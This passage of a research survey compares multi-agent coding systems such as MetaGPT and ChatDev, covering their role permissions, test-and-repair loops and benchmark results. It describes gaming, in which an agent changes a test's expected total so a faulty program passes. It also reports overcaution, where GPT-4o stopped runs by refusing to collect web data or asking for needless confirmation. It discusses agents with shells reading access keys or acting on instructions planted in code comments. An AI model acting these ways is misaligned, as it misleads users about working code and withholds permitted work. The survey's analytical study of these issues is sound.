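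| AgentVerse | The recruiter, the experts and the evaluator | Reviewers, to the solver; the evaluator, to the recruiter | No, the recruiter writes them | Yes, in the GPT-4 coding experiments |
| AgentCoder | The programmer and the test designer | The script, to the programmer only | Yes, three | Yes, an agent writes them and a script runs them |
| Think-on-Process | The model that chooses the phases, then as in ChatDev | As in ChatDev, if the sequence includes review or testing | Yes, seven, but the phases vary | As in ChatDev |
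| LATTE | The lead; workers see their own subtasks | The lead can order a check; any agent can add a repair task | Lead and workers are fixed, but their subtasks vary | No, workers can do both |

Published figures for these systems' token use are hard to compare because they measure different things. Qian and colleagues found that ChatDev used fewer tokens than MetaGPT, about 22,900 against 29,300 per program. Huang and colleagues found that ChatDev used about a third more than MetaGPT on HumanEval. Qian's team had both systems build small programs with GPT-3.5, whereas Huang's figures are for single functions with GPT-4. Huang's team also counted only the tokens that agents write, which understates MetaGPT's token use because its agents read about four times as much as they write.

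By the same count, AgentCoder used 41% as many tokens as MetaGPT on HumanEval and 32% as many on MBPP. Its small team has an advantage on these problems because a product manager and an architect can add little to a single function that is already specified.

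## What each role is allowed to do

AgentCoder's agents only write text, and an ordinary script runs their code. MetaGPT gives some of its agents tools, such as a web search or a terminal. The tools each role has differ between the 2023 paper, the released code and later versions.

### Tools by role

Hong and colleagues let the product manager search the web and the engineer run code, including tests it writes for its own work. In the released code, the tester, QaEngineer, does that job instead.

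The released code provides weaker evidence for the web search. A Chinese blog post, *2.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (ProductManager 角色)*, reproduces the product manager's file, which imports three actions: UserRequirement, PrepareDocuments and WritePRD. None of the names refers to a search, so the search is either part of one of these actions or missing from that version.

At first, the architect could only write. In *architect.py*, alexanderwu (2023) gives it a single action, WriteDesign, which starts when a PRD appears. One of its constraints is to "specify good open source tools as much as possible", but the architect can only recommend these tools. For the expense tracker, it could name a charting library but could not download it to see whether it works. A later version of the file widens the architect's goal from a "python system" to a "software system" but imports the same two actions, so the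 architect's abilities apparently did not change.

The best evidence of what the project manager can do is an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent systems hosted at MIT. The entry lists the actions available to MetaGPT's roles, including writePRD, writeDesign, writeTasks, writeCode and writeCodeReview. The project manager's action is writeTasks, which produces the task list.

The engineer has more actions than the architect or the project manager. In MetaGPT's released code, the engineer file imports actions for writing code, reviewing it, summarising it, fixing bugs and planning changes to an existing project. These actions produce text, and the engineer passes the finished code to the tester.

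However, the team may not include a tester. In a blog's copy of MetaGPT's start-up function, the option to run tests is off by default, and MetaGPT's package page lists the company's staff as product managers, architects, project managers and engineers, with no testers. A user who accepts the defaults therefore probably gets a company where nobody runs tests. The same function turns code review on, although the engineer's file has it off, so what a role can do also depends on how the user starts the program.

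Later versions of MetaGPT added tools for searching and browsing the web. A copy of its tools folder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, includes code for connecting to several search services and for controlling a web browser with the programs Playwright or Selenium. DeepWisdom's documentation describes a researcher role, not one of the original five, that ranks the addresses a search returns, opens the best ones in the browser and summarizes each page. An agent in this role can bring text from any public website into the system.

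In February 2024, MetaGPT's developers also introduced the Data Interpreter, a role for data analysis. In the example on the package page, the user asks it to analyse a well-known set of flower measurements and include a plot. To produce the plot, the role needs to run the code it writes.

An online tutorial on MetaGPT describes tools that are "strictly aligned with agent roles". Product managers have tools for market analysis, architects have tools for drawing designs, and engineers have an editor, a terminal and a code review tool. A terminal passes commands to a shell, which can start almost any program on the machine. Two notices of security flaws, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5972* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-5974* (2026), confirm that MetaGPT releases up to 0.8.1 contain functions for running shell commands.

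In the trial run that Qian and colleagues describe for ChatDev, the programmer and the tester both work from the result of running the program. Permission to execute code is therefore tied to the testing phase as much as to either agent.

The table shows which tools each role has and which documents it works with. "None named" means the sources for that role mention no such tool.

| Role | Reads | Writes | Fetches from the network | Executes |
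|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT product manager | The user's request | PRD | Web search, according to the paper; later, market analysis tools | None named |
| MetaGPT architect | PRD | Design; later, diagrams | None named | None named |
| MetaGPT project manager | Design | Task list | None named | None named |
| MetaGPT engineer | Design, task list, other code files | Code | None named | Code and tests, according to the paper; later, terminal commands |
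| MetaGPT tester | Code | Unit tests | None named | Tests, in the released code, if the user switches them on |
| ChatDev programmer | Solutions from earlier phases, current dialogue | Code | None named | Works from the result of the trial run |
| ChatDev tester | Solutions from earlier phases, current dialogue, errors | Instructions for repair | None named | Works from the result of the trial run |

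The network column doesn't fully show what a role with a terminal can do online. The engineer, for example, has no separate tool for downloading files, but it can download them by typing a command.

### Instructions and permissions

A role describes what a model should do, and a permission determines what happens when the model tries to do something else. The two are easy to confuse because both can appear in the same prompt. "You are a tester and may only run tests" is only an instruction, even though it sounds like a permission, unless something outside the model checks the tester's requests.

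Qian and colleagues write the creation of ChatDev's two agents as a pair of formulas:

*I* = ρ(LLM, *P*ᵢ)  and  *A* = ρ(LLM, *P*ₐ)

LLM is the language model, *P*ᵢ and *P*ₐ are the opening instructions for the instructor and the assistant, and ρ is the step that assigns a role. In practice, ρ places the instructions in the system message, a part of the prompt reserved for whoever sets up the agent. Both formulas use the same model, so only the instructions make one copy a tester and the other a programmer.

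These instructions also list the external tools that an agent can use, but listing a tool does not connect it. If a developer adds "you can search the web" to the tester's prompt without connecting a search function, the tester will write search requests that get no response. It is riskier to remove web search from the prompt while the program still responds to search requests, because an agent that happens to write one will get results.

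LATTE, the system with the shared task graph, has both kinds of limit. Mieczkowski and colleagues print the prompt for its lead agent, which includes the sentence "Do NOT edit files yourself". The same prompt gives the lead an action that runs a Python script, which can normally create, change or delete files. If the lead noticed the missing year in the expense tracker, it could correct the file with a few lines of Python. Models usually follow such instructions, so the ban may work well in practice, but it depends entirely on the model obeying it unless the program also restricts what the script can do.

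LATTE's rules for the task graph are stricter. Each of its seven operations takes effect only if certain conditions hold. For example, a worker can mark a subtask complete only if the subtask is in progress and belongs to that worker. If two workers claim the same subtask at once, the surrounding program assigns it to one of them. Mieczkowski and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems, which left such rules "implicit in role prompts". A program that checks the conditions can reject a worker's request to close another worker's subtask, however the worker justifies it.

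These checks protect the graph but not the project's files, which LATTE's agents still sometimes overwrote. A worker that can edit the project can change *storage.py* even if the graph assigns that file to another worker, unless the program also checks which worker edits each file.

Limits on reading differ in the same way. MetaGPT's subscriptions filter out distractions, but Hong and colleagues let any agent fetch any document from the message pool. In ChatDev, the programmer cannot look up the discussion between the chief executive and the technology officer, because the program passes on only the solution.

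Leaving information out of a prompt restricts an agent only if the agent can't get it another way. An agent that can open files may find the same information in a log on the disk. Mieczkowski and colleagues limit the lead's prompt to the last 10 messages and a worker's prompt to the last 20, which keeps prompts short. This limit would do little to protect a password in an older message if the program also saved that message in the project folder.

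### One user account for the whole company

The operating system enforces its own permissions, which apply to user accounts rather than to roles such as product manager or tester. Each process, or running program, belongs to a user account. When a process tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether that account is allowed to open it.

A user can start the whole MetaGPT company with one command, or with a single Python function that imports all five roles into the same program. The agents are parts of that program and, unless a developer has arranged otherwise, all run under one account. The operating system therefore treats the engineer, Alex, and the tester, Edward, as the same user when they open files.

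According to the package page, new projects go into a folder named *workspace*, inside the folder the user started from. The configuration file with the model provider's access key is in the home directory, but the operating system does not confine programs to the workspace. The home directory may also hold the user's photographs, other projects and the keys for publishing code.

Suppose the tester runs the unit tests for the expense tracker. The program starts a new process, which normally inherits the account's rights. The tests need only *expense.py*, *storage.py* and *report.py*, but the process can also open the configuration file that contains the access key and connect to the internet. Leaving keys out of the tester's role does not restrict the process. Only a limit outside the prompt, such as a separate account or a container, could block this access.

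A shared folder also lets one role change another's work. The tutorial gives a sample message telling Bob, the architect, that the PRD is ready at *docs/PRD.md* and asking him for a design. The architect needs to read that file, but if its file tool can also write to the folder, it could alter the PRD. The project manager or a human reader might then mistake the altered version for the product manager's work. A developer could prevent this by giving the architect a tool that can read the PRD but write only the design.

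An agent without an execution tool can still make the machine do things if another agent runs the code it writes. In the released version of MetaGPT, the engineer can write *report.py* and leave the tester to run it. When the tester's process loads the file, it executes the engineer's code with the full rights of the account it runs under.

Neither AgentCoder's programmer nor its test designer can start a process, but a script runs the code both write, so a harmful line in the program or the tests would still take effect.

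### Tool lists for individual agents

Some current coding programs let users choose which tools each agent can use. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a user can define sub-agents, which are helper agents with their own instructions, and give each a list of permitted tools. A reviewer could have tools for reading and searching files, and a programmer could also have an editor and a shell.

Such a list becomes a permission if the surrounding program checks it at every request. In outline:

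```
when an agent requests a tool:
    if the tool is on this agent's list:
        carry out the request and return the result
    otherwise:
        refuse, and tell the agent that it lacks the tool
```

The check happens outside the model, so the agent cannot change the outcome by arguing. If the expense tracker's reviewer has only reading and search tools, it can recommend a correction to *report.py* but cannot make it, even if it reads an instruction to do so from another agent or in a code comment. The "strictly aligned" tools in the MetaGPT tutorial would offer the same protection if the program refused requests for another role's tools. If the program only described different tools to different roles, the restriction would depend on the model not requesting another role's tools.

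A shell undermines most of these distinctions because it gives a role access to nearly everything the account permits, even if the role has only two or three tools. The code in the outline checks only the tool's name, not what a command will do. If the operator removes the editor from the reviewer's list but leaves the shell so that the reviewer can look at the project's history, the reviewer can still change files through shell commands and, unless something blocks the connection, download others.

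An operator can restrict an agent's shell to certain commands. This works best for simple commands with fixed inputs, such as one that displays the current date, and poorly for commands that run other code. A rule that permits only the Python interpreter still permits any program written in Python. Permitting only the project's test command has a similar problem, because test files are also programs, and an agent that can write and run a test can put any code in it.

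Separate tool lists are still useful for roles that don't need to run code. The architect reads the PRD and writes a design, the project manager reads the design and writes a task list, and neither needs a shell. Without one, either can be misled into writing a bad document but cannot start a process directly. A tool list cannot keep the tester from starting processes, because the tester's job is to run code that other agents wrote.

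## How the test-and-repair loop works

When a program fails, the surrounding system can put the error message into an agent's next prompt and ask for a fix. The agent changes the code, and the system runs it again. Hong and colleagues call this executable feedback. The cycle ends when the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts.

### From a test to a repair

In outline, the loop works like this:

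```
write tests for the code
repeat:
    prepare the environment (project files, software libraries)
    start a process that runs the tests, with a time limit
    collect the output and any error messages
    if every test passes:
        accept the code and stop
    if no attempts are left:
        stop and report the failed tests
    decide what is at fault:
        the code        -> the engineer repairs it
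        the test        -> the tester repairs it
        the environment -> install or correct what is missing
```

The environment matters because even a correct program that draws charts stops at once on a machine without the charting library. Hong and colleagues list the corrections people had to make in 11 projects from a version of MetaGPT that did not run its code. In four projects, the corrections involved missing or unsuitable libraries.

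The system then starts a process. In MetaGPT, the tester does this through an action named RunCode, whose function *run_script()* passes a command to Python's standard tool for starting other programs. *CVE-2024-23750* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes this step in its report of a security flaw in MetaGPT releases up to 0.6.4.

The process returns whatever the program printed and any error message. A program stuck in an endless loop may return nothing, so the system needs a time limit after which it stops the process and reports a failure. The time limit can also make the system report a failure for a working game such as 2048, because the game stays open while it waits for the player. Unit tests mostly avoid this problem by calling single functions instead of starting the whole game.

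Deciding what went wrong is the hardest step, because an error message shows where the process stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. AgentCoder sends every error to the programmer without this diagnosis. According to Mieczkowski and colleagues, the tester in MetaGPT's released code repeatedly writes tests, runs code and debugs errors itself. Researchers have also trained a model on records of MetaGPT runs to estimate which agent caused a failure.

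The limit on attempts prevents two agents that can't fix the code from running indefinitely and adding to the bill. The loop can therefore end while the program still fails a test.

### The engineer's loop and the tester's loop

MetaGPT has two versions of this loop, and they are easy to confuse.

| | In the 2023 paper | In the released code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes and runs the tests | The engineer | The tester |
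| When | During coding, before the next task | After the engineer hands over the code |
| Who debugs | The engineer | The tester |
| Limit | 3 retries | 5 rounds in the 2026 experiments |

In Hong and colleagues' version, the engineer writes a piece of code, tests it and moves on to the next task only if the result is satisfactory. Otherwise it debugs the code. Its memory holds its earlier attempts and their results, and it compares the error with the product requirements document, the design and the other code files. This comparison gives it some chance of noticing that a function passes its test but does not fit the requirements.

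In the released code, the tester runs the test-and-repair loop. It already did so in version 0.1, which Mieczkowski and colleagues used and which dates from the months around the paper's publication.

They allowed the tester five rounds and wrote that this matched the original paper's limit, but that paper gives a maximum of three retries. The two extra rounds probably matter less than the change of role, although a tester that reads the code first can still copy the engineer's mistakes into its tests.

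Another limit caps the number of rounds for the whole team. The default is five in a blog's copy of the start-up function from MetaGPT, Hong and colleagues' system, while Mieczkowski and colleagues gave each MetaGPT run 40. The four roles before the tester use up some of these rounds, so a user who switches the tests on should check this limit too.

### One failing test, two repairs

Suppose the engineer of the expense tracker writes a function in *expense.py* that turns the user's typing into a record:

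```
def make_expense(amount_text, category, month):
    cents = int(float(amount_text) * 100)
    return Expense(cents, category, month)
```

The tester writes a test with two expenses in March and one in April:

```
def test_march_total():
    expenses = [make_expense("4.35", "coffee", "March"),
                make_expense("10.00", "lunch", "March"),
                make_expense("3.00", "bus", "April")]
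    assert monthly_total(expenses, "March") == 1435
```

The last line makes the test fail unless the March total is 1,435 cents.

On the first run, the test stops with the message "name 'make_expense' is not defined". The function exists, but the test file does not load it. The test that Hong and colleagues print for their drawing program has the same mistake. Because the error is in the test, the tester adds two lines that load the functions from *expense.py* and *report.py*, and leaves the engineer's code unchanged.

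The second run gets further and fails with "assert 1434 == 1435". One cent is missing, and the message does not show whether the code or the test is wrong. Adding 4.35 and 10.00 by hand gives 14.35, so the test is right and the engineer must fix the code. Python stores 4.35 as a number slightly below 4.35, and multiplying it by 100 gives 434.99999999999994. The function *int* then cuts off everything after the decimal point. The engineer replaces *int* with *round*, and the third run passes.

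The architect had specified whole cents to avoid this kind of rounding error, but the error occurred when the program converted the amount to cents.

The tester could also have made the test pass by changing the expected total to 1,434, or the engineer could have done so by adding a cent to every monthly total. Both changes would have been worse, but the loop would still have reported success.

### How much running the code helped

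Hong and colleagues tested how much executable feedback helps on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They measured pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves with the first program it submits, and allowed repairs before submission. Running the code raised pass@1 by 4.2 percentage points to 85.9% on HumanEval, and by 5.4 points to 87.7% on MBPP.

The loop raised the number of solved problems by about 7 out of 164 in HumanEval and about 23 out of 427 in MBPP. This removed roughly 23% of the remaining failures in HumanEval and 30% in MBPP.

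Chance could explain part of the HumanEval gain. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone on HumanEval, five times in each of three setups, the best and worst scores within a setup differed by 3 to 4 points. But the gain appeared on both collections, and was greater on the larger one, so I would be surprised if luck explained all of it.

The researchers also compared the two versions on seven small software projects:

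| Average per project | Without running code | With running code |
|---|---|---|
| Executability, from 1 (fails) to 4 (flawless) | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 195 | 251 |
| Tokens | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Time in seconds | 503 | 541 |

Executability hardly changed, though a score of 3.67 leaves little room for improvement. The fall in manual corrections is more useful to someone who wants a working program. Each correction changes at most three lines, typically to fix a faulty import, a wrong class name or an incomplete file path. Such mistakes often make a program fail on its first run. The loop used 27% more tokens and took 38 seconds longer. The programs were also longer, perhaps because their measured length includes the engineer's tests.

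These figures do not fit well with others in the same paper. A second table gives MetaGPT an average executability of 3.9 on the seven projects, not 3.75. Another lists 10 corrections across the same projects for the version that did not run its code, or about 1.4 per project, not 2.25. If that lower count is the better baseline, the loop saved about 0.6 corrections per project instead of 1.4. The tables may come from different runs. It is plausible that the loop helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

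The gains also provide little evidence about the value of a separate tester. In the loop Hong and colleagues describe, the engineer runs the tests. When they measured the contribution of individual roles, they varied the product manager, the architect and the project manager but not the tester.

### When a team cannot act on a failure

A failed test helps only if the team can still change its work. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave agents a debugging task with eight planted bugs and access to the full set of tests. LATTE and a team without a lead both reached 100% accuracy, a team with a lead but no task graph reached 90%, a team with a fixed plan reached 44%, and MetaGPT reached 32%.

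The agents with the fixed plan could run the tests any number of times within their 40 rounds. Their prompt told them to add a repair task if tests were still failing, but the program had disabled that action. They also could not reassign a stuck agent's work, so the missing repair tasks may not explain the whole gap. MetaGPT also fixed its plan before any agent ran a test.

### Wrong tests and weak tests

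A wrong test can lead the engineer to break correct code. Suppose the tester had included the April bus fare by mistake and expected a March total of 1,735 cents. The engineer could make that test pass by removing the condition on the month, and *monthly_total* would then add up every expense in the file.

The more tests there are, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. With GPT-3.5, 88% of the tests from AgentCoder's test designer were correct on HumanEval. If each test independently had an 88% chance of being correct, all five tests in a set would be correct only 53% of the time. For the single agent that wrote code and tests together, 61% of the tests were correct, which would lower the figure to 8%. Mistakes probably cluster on the harder problems, so fully correct sets should be more common than this. But a loop that always changes the code when a test fails will still damage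 some good programs.

If a weak test passes on faulty code, the loop stops and the fault goes unnoticed. Neither of the two tests that Hong and colleagues print presses the button for choosing a colour. One sets the colour to white and then checks that it is white, and the other checks that the starting colour is black. Once the missing import is fixed, the first test would pass even if the button did nothing.

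A developer can check the strength of a test by planting a mistake in the code and seeing whether the test fails. If the developer emptied the function behind the colour button, both printed tests would still pass. In the expense tracker, removing the condition on the month would make the March test fail, so that test protects against one error.

Some experiments on self-repair avoid these problems by supplying correct tests from outside, which the system uses to decide when a program needs repair. Their results show how well a model repairs code when the tests are correct. A user who types a one-sentence request for an expense tracker has no such tests to supply.

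### Run-time traces

Even a correct test may reveal little about the cause of a failure. The message "assert 1434 == 1435" could also come from a mistake in *monthly_total*, and a bare "failed" could come from almost any mistake. If the engineer guesses wrong, its repair can add a second mistake, and the next failure then results from both. After a few rounds, the program may be further from working than at the start.

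In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have tried to reduce the guessing with run-time traces, which record the values that a program computes as it runs. For the March test, a shortened trace could look like this:

```
make_expense("4.35", "coffee", "March")
    float(amount_text) * 100    434.99999999999994
    cents                       434
make_expense("10.00", "lunch", "March")
    cents                       1000
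monthly_total(expenses, "March")
    result                      1434
```

The sum is correct for its inputs, and the cent disappears between the first two values. An engineer that sees this has no reason to change *monthly_total*. The trace also helps show whether the test is wrong, because 4.35 should become 435 cents, not 434. Some methods leave out the test result and ask the model to judge the program from the intermediate values alone. A wrong expected answer then cannot affect its judgment, although the model can still misjudge the values.

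A trace of a loop over 100,000 expenses has at least 100,000 entries, far more than is useful in a prompt, so the system has to choose which values to keep and may drop one needed to find the bug. A trace also records only what the program did, so it would not show that the expense tracker's design leaves out the year.

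## Whether dividing the work into roles improves the software

In 2023, the MetaGPT and ChatDev papers each reported that its team of agents wrote better software than a single model. Other researchers have since measured much lower success rates. Few of these tests compare a team with a single agent that has the same tools and budget, which is the comparison a user would need.

### Two sets of short problems

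With GPT-4, MetaGPT reached a pass@1 of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, higher than any earlier system in Hong and colleagues' comparison.

Pass@1 is a special case of pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* submitted programs is correct. If a system writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass the tests, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen programs are wrong. With five programs, three of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and pass@1 is simply 3/5, or 60%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

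Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with GPT-4 working alone, using the HumanEval score of 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, which puts MetaGPT 19 points ahead. But in their own runs, GPT-4 averaged 72.4% when they sent it the bare problems, and 81.2% when a script extracted the code from each reply before testing it. Some of the earlier failures were probably correct functions surrounded by English sentences, which Python cannot run.

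MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval, 4.7 points above GPT-4 alone at 81.2%, and running the code accounts for 4.2 of those points. Without that step, MetaGPT scored about 81.7%, a lead of less than one problem out of 164. The HumanEval result therefore offers almost no evidence that the other roles helped, which is unsurprising because the benchmark asks for single functions that are already specified. Hong and colleagues report results without code execution only for HumanEval, so the roles may have contributed more on MBPP.

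Both scores are now dated. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Anthropic reported HumanEval scores for single models of about 90% for GPT-4o and 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problems have also been public since 2021, so many of them are probably in newer models' training data. Tests of whether a team of models helps would need to use larger programs.

### Seven small projects

Hong and colleagues also wrote SoftwareDev, a collection of 70 requests for whole programs, and used seven of them to compare MetaGPT with other systems. Five of the seven are games: Snake, 2048, Flappy Bird, a brick breaker and a tank battle. The other two are a spreadsheet viewer and a small customer database.

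| Average per project | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Executability, from 1 (fails) to 4 (flawless) | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Time in seconds | 762 | 541 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| Code files | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 251.4 |

Human raters gave the executability scores, which a second table lists by project. MetaGPT gets a 4 for every project except Flappy Bird, which gets a 3. ChatDev also gets a 4 for the spreadsheet viewer but a 1 for both 2048 and the brick breaker. AgentVerse gets a 1 for all seven projects. Its developers had reported that it built a working calculator, so Hong and colleagues' setup may partly explain its low scores.

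The seven projects were probably easier than the rest of the collection, which includes a request to transcribe audio into sheet music. MetaGPT without code execution averaged 3.67 on the seven and 3.36 on all 70.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Seven whole-number scores cannot average 3.75 or 2.25, because their total would not be a whole number, so the main table probably combines several raters or covers a different number of projects. In another test, on five projects with detailed requests, MetaGPT's programs averaged a "flawless" 4.0 but needed an average of 1.6 manual corrections each, so the raters may have judged programs after a person had repaired them. If so, the number of corrections, on which MetaGPT also leads, is a better measure of what the agents achieved on their own.

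### Tokens per line

Hong and colleagues also compare the systems by "productivity", the number of tokens used per line of code, where a lower figure is supposed to be better:

```
MetaGPT:  31,255 tokens / 251.4 lines = 124.3 tokens per line
ChatDev:  19,292 tokens /  77.5 lines = 248.9 tokens per line
```

MetaGPT looks twice as efficient as ChatDev in tokens per line of code because its programs were more than three times as long. ChatDev used 38% fewer tokens in total.

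A longer program isn't necessarily better. Suppose a team spends 30,000 tokens on an expense tracker of 150 lines, or 200 tokens per line. If the engineer used another 2,000 tokens to stretch the program to 300 lines, the figure would drop to 107. The team would appear nearly twice as productive, but the user would pay more for a program that does the same thing and takes longer to read.

Some of MetaGPT's extra lines were surely useful, since its programs also scored higher. But tokens per line counts useful lines and padding alike, so tokens per working program would be a fairer measure of efficiency.

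### Removing roles from MetaGPT

To find out what each role contributes, Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT with some of its agents missing:

| Agents | Lines | Cost | Manual corrections | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
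| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The engineer alone produced programs that failed, while the full group produced flawless ones and cost 47 cents (51%) more. If this result held in general, the extra money would be well spent.

However, the experiment covers only two projects, with one score for each. The rise in the average from 2.5 to 4.0 when the project manager joins is therefore only three rating points in total, and a single lucky run could account for much of it. The project manager made no difference to executability when the architect was missing, perhaps because a task list is of little use without a design to base it on, or perhaps by chance.

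The tester does not appear in any row of the table. In a 2025 experiment on attacks against simulated software teams, adding a tester and a reviewer did not significantly improve accuracy.

The comparison was also unfair to the lone engineer, because MetaGPT's engineer is designed to work from a design and a task list, and here it had neither. A better test of dividing the work into roles would have one agent write the requirements, the design and the code in turn. The experiment shows that MetaGPT's engineer depends on the other agents' documents, but a single agent might have written those documents just as well.

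The choice of model mattered about as much as the roles did. On five projects, the same simulated company averaged 3.8 for executability with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model specialised in programming.

### ChatDev's own comparison

Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, reached the opposite ranking. They collected 1,200 software requests covering education, work, life, games and creative tools, and compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and the single agent GPT-Engineer. All three systems used GPT-3.5.

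| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| Executability | 36% | 41% | 88% |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quality | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Tokens per line | 102 | 191 | 159 |
| Tokens per program that runs | 20,000 | 71,000 | 26,000 |

The last two rows follow from the token counts, program lengths and success rates that Qian and colleagues report. Completeness is the share of programs without unfinished placeholders. Executability is the share that compile and run directly, unlike the measure of the same name in the MetaGPT tests, which is a four-point rating. Consistency is how similar the request and the code are after a model converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Quality is the product of the other three, which for ChatDev is 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40.

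A program can do well on all of these measures without doing its job. A 2048 game that opens a window but ignores the arrow keys would count as executable. It might also contain no placeholders, and its code would still look related to 2048. Qian and colleagues explain that it was impractical to write tests for so many different programs, many of them with graphical interfaces.

People also compared the programs in pairs, which gives a better idea of whether the software was any good. They preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases and MetaGPT's in 8%. GPT-4 made the same comparison and chose ChatDev's 57% of the time and MetaGPT's 38%.

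With this model, MetaGPT's five roles brought very little improvement even over the single agent, GPT-Engineer. MetaGPT used four times as many tokens and took ten times as long, but only 41% of its programs ran, compared with 36% for GPT-Engineer, and slightly fewer were complete.

The weaker model could explain part of the reversal, because MetaGPT's agents have to produce documents in strict formats. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for running many multi-agent systems, provides some indirect evidence. When AgentVerse ran on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, formatting mistakes caused 53% of its errors on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of maths problems. For example, the recruiter can fail to list the required number of agents in the prescribed form. These were not software tasks, but a badly formatted PRD from the product manager could stop MetaGPT in the same way.

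Each team also ran its competitor's system itself. Developers know how to get the best results from their own program and may not notice when another one is badly configured, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how the systems were run rather than from the use of documents or dialogue.

### What ChatDev's roles contributed

ChatDev's advantage over GPT-Engineer is easier to assess because the token counts allow a rough adjustment for the resources each system uses. With the tokens ChatDev uses in one run, a user could run GPT-Engineer about three times and keep a program that starts. GPT-Engineer's success rate is 35.8%, so if the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one program would run is 1 − (1 − 0.358)³, or 74%. This is still below ChatDev's 88%, and the real figure is probably lower because attempts at the same request tend to fail together.

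ChatDev therefore seems worth the extra tokens to someone who wants a program that runs. But GPT-Engineer works in a single step, so the calculation does not show how well one agent would do if it could also run its program, read the errors and try again.

Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after each phase to see which phases improved the software. In their first version, 77% of programs ran. The share was 74% after the agents filled in unfinished parts, 81% after code review and 88% after the trial run. Review and testing together raised the share by 14 percentage points, but most of ChatDev's lead over GPT-Engineer existed before either began. ChatDev's design discussion or its more detailed prompts may explain that lead.

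In "ChatDev: Communicative Agents for Software Development", removing the role descriptions from all the agents' prompts lowered executability from 88% to 58% and quality from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop in any of the paper's tests. Based on the agents' dialogues, the paper concludes that a programmer whose role mentions a preference for graphical interfaces writes programs with windows and buttons, while one without it defaults to the command line. It also concludes that a reviewer described as careful about bugs finds more of them than one without a role, whose vague suggestions change little.

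This is good evidence that role descriptions help, but not that the roles need separate agents. The version without roles still had several agents talking in pairs. A preference for graphical interfaces is also just an instruction that a user could give to a single agent.

Qian and colleagues warn that people may overestimate what ChatDev's agents can do, because the programs often contain only simple logic. An information system, for example, may return fixed sample values instead of looking anything up in a database. They consider ChatDev better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

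### Failure rates in later studies

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined why teams of agents often bring only small gains on popular benchmarks. They collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. On their ProgramDev set of programming tasks, ChatDev succeeded in 33% of cases and MetaGPT in 40%.

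An earlier version of their paper gave 25% for ChatDev and 66% for MetaGPT. The order is the same in the later version, but the gap shrank from 41 points to 7. Different tasks, models or standards of judgement could have caused the change, so neither pair of figures is a fixed property of the two systems.

They read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first covers flaws in the system's design and instructions, including agents that repeat completed steps. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input. The third covers missing or inadequate checks of the result. In the expense tracker, an engineer that guesses what an unclear design means would belong to the second group, and a tester that approves the program because it starts would belong to the third.

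Counting such failures does not by itself show what made a run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that diagnose problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition may simply be part of exploring a problem. Not checking the result, by contrast, strongly predicted failure. Studies that look only at failed runs cannot show which behaviours are also common in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its classification does not capture all the problems in successful runs.

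The categories also give a developer little help in choosing a design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a system's structure alone which of the 14 failures is most likely.

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, tested a much later release of MetaGPT, 0.8.1, with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They compared it with the agent systems TaskWeaver and AutoGen on 34 tasks in data analysis, file handling and collecting information from web pages. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

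| Tasks solved | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 50% | 59% |
| MetaGPT | 47% | 50% |
| AutoGen | 38% | 50% |

With GPT-4o, MetaGPT solved 16 tasks and TaskWeaver 17. The comparison gives no reason to prefer a simulated company to TaskWeaver's simpler arrangement, in which a planner divides the job and another agent writes code for each step. Both success rates would also be lower if Lu and colleagues had not left out tasks that no agent could solve even in part.

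The larger model, GPT-4o, did worse in all three systems. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, as the model asked for unnecessary confirmations or refused to collect data from websites, and the run then stopped. In one case, the user asked whether two quantities had a linear relationship, and the planner added a step asking the user to confirm the use of linear analysis. Asking questions helped ChatDev's agents, but it can end the run in a system where nobody can answer.

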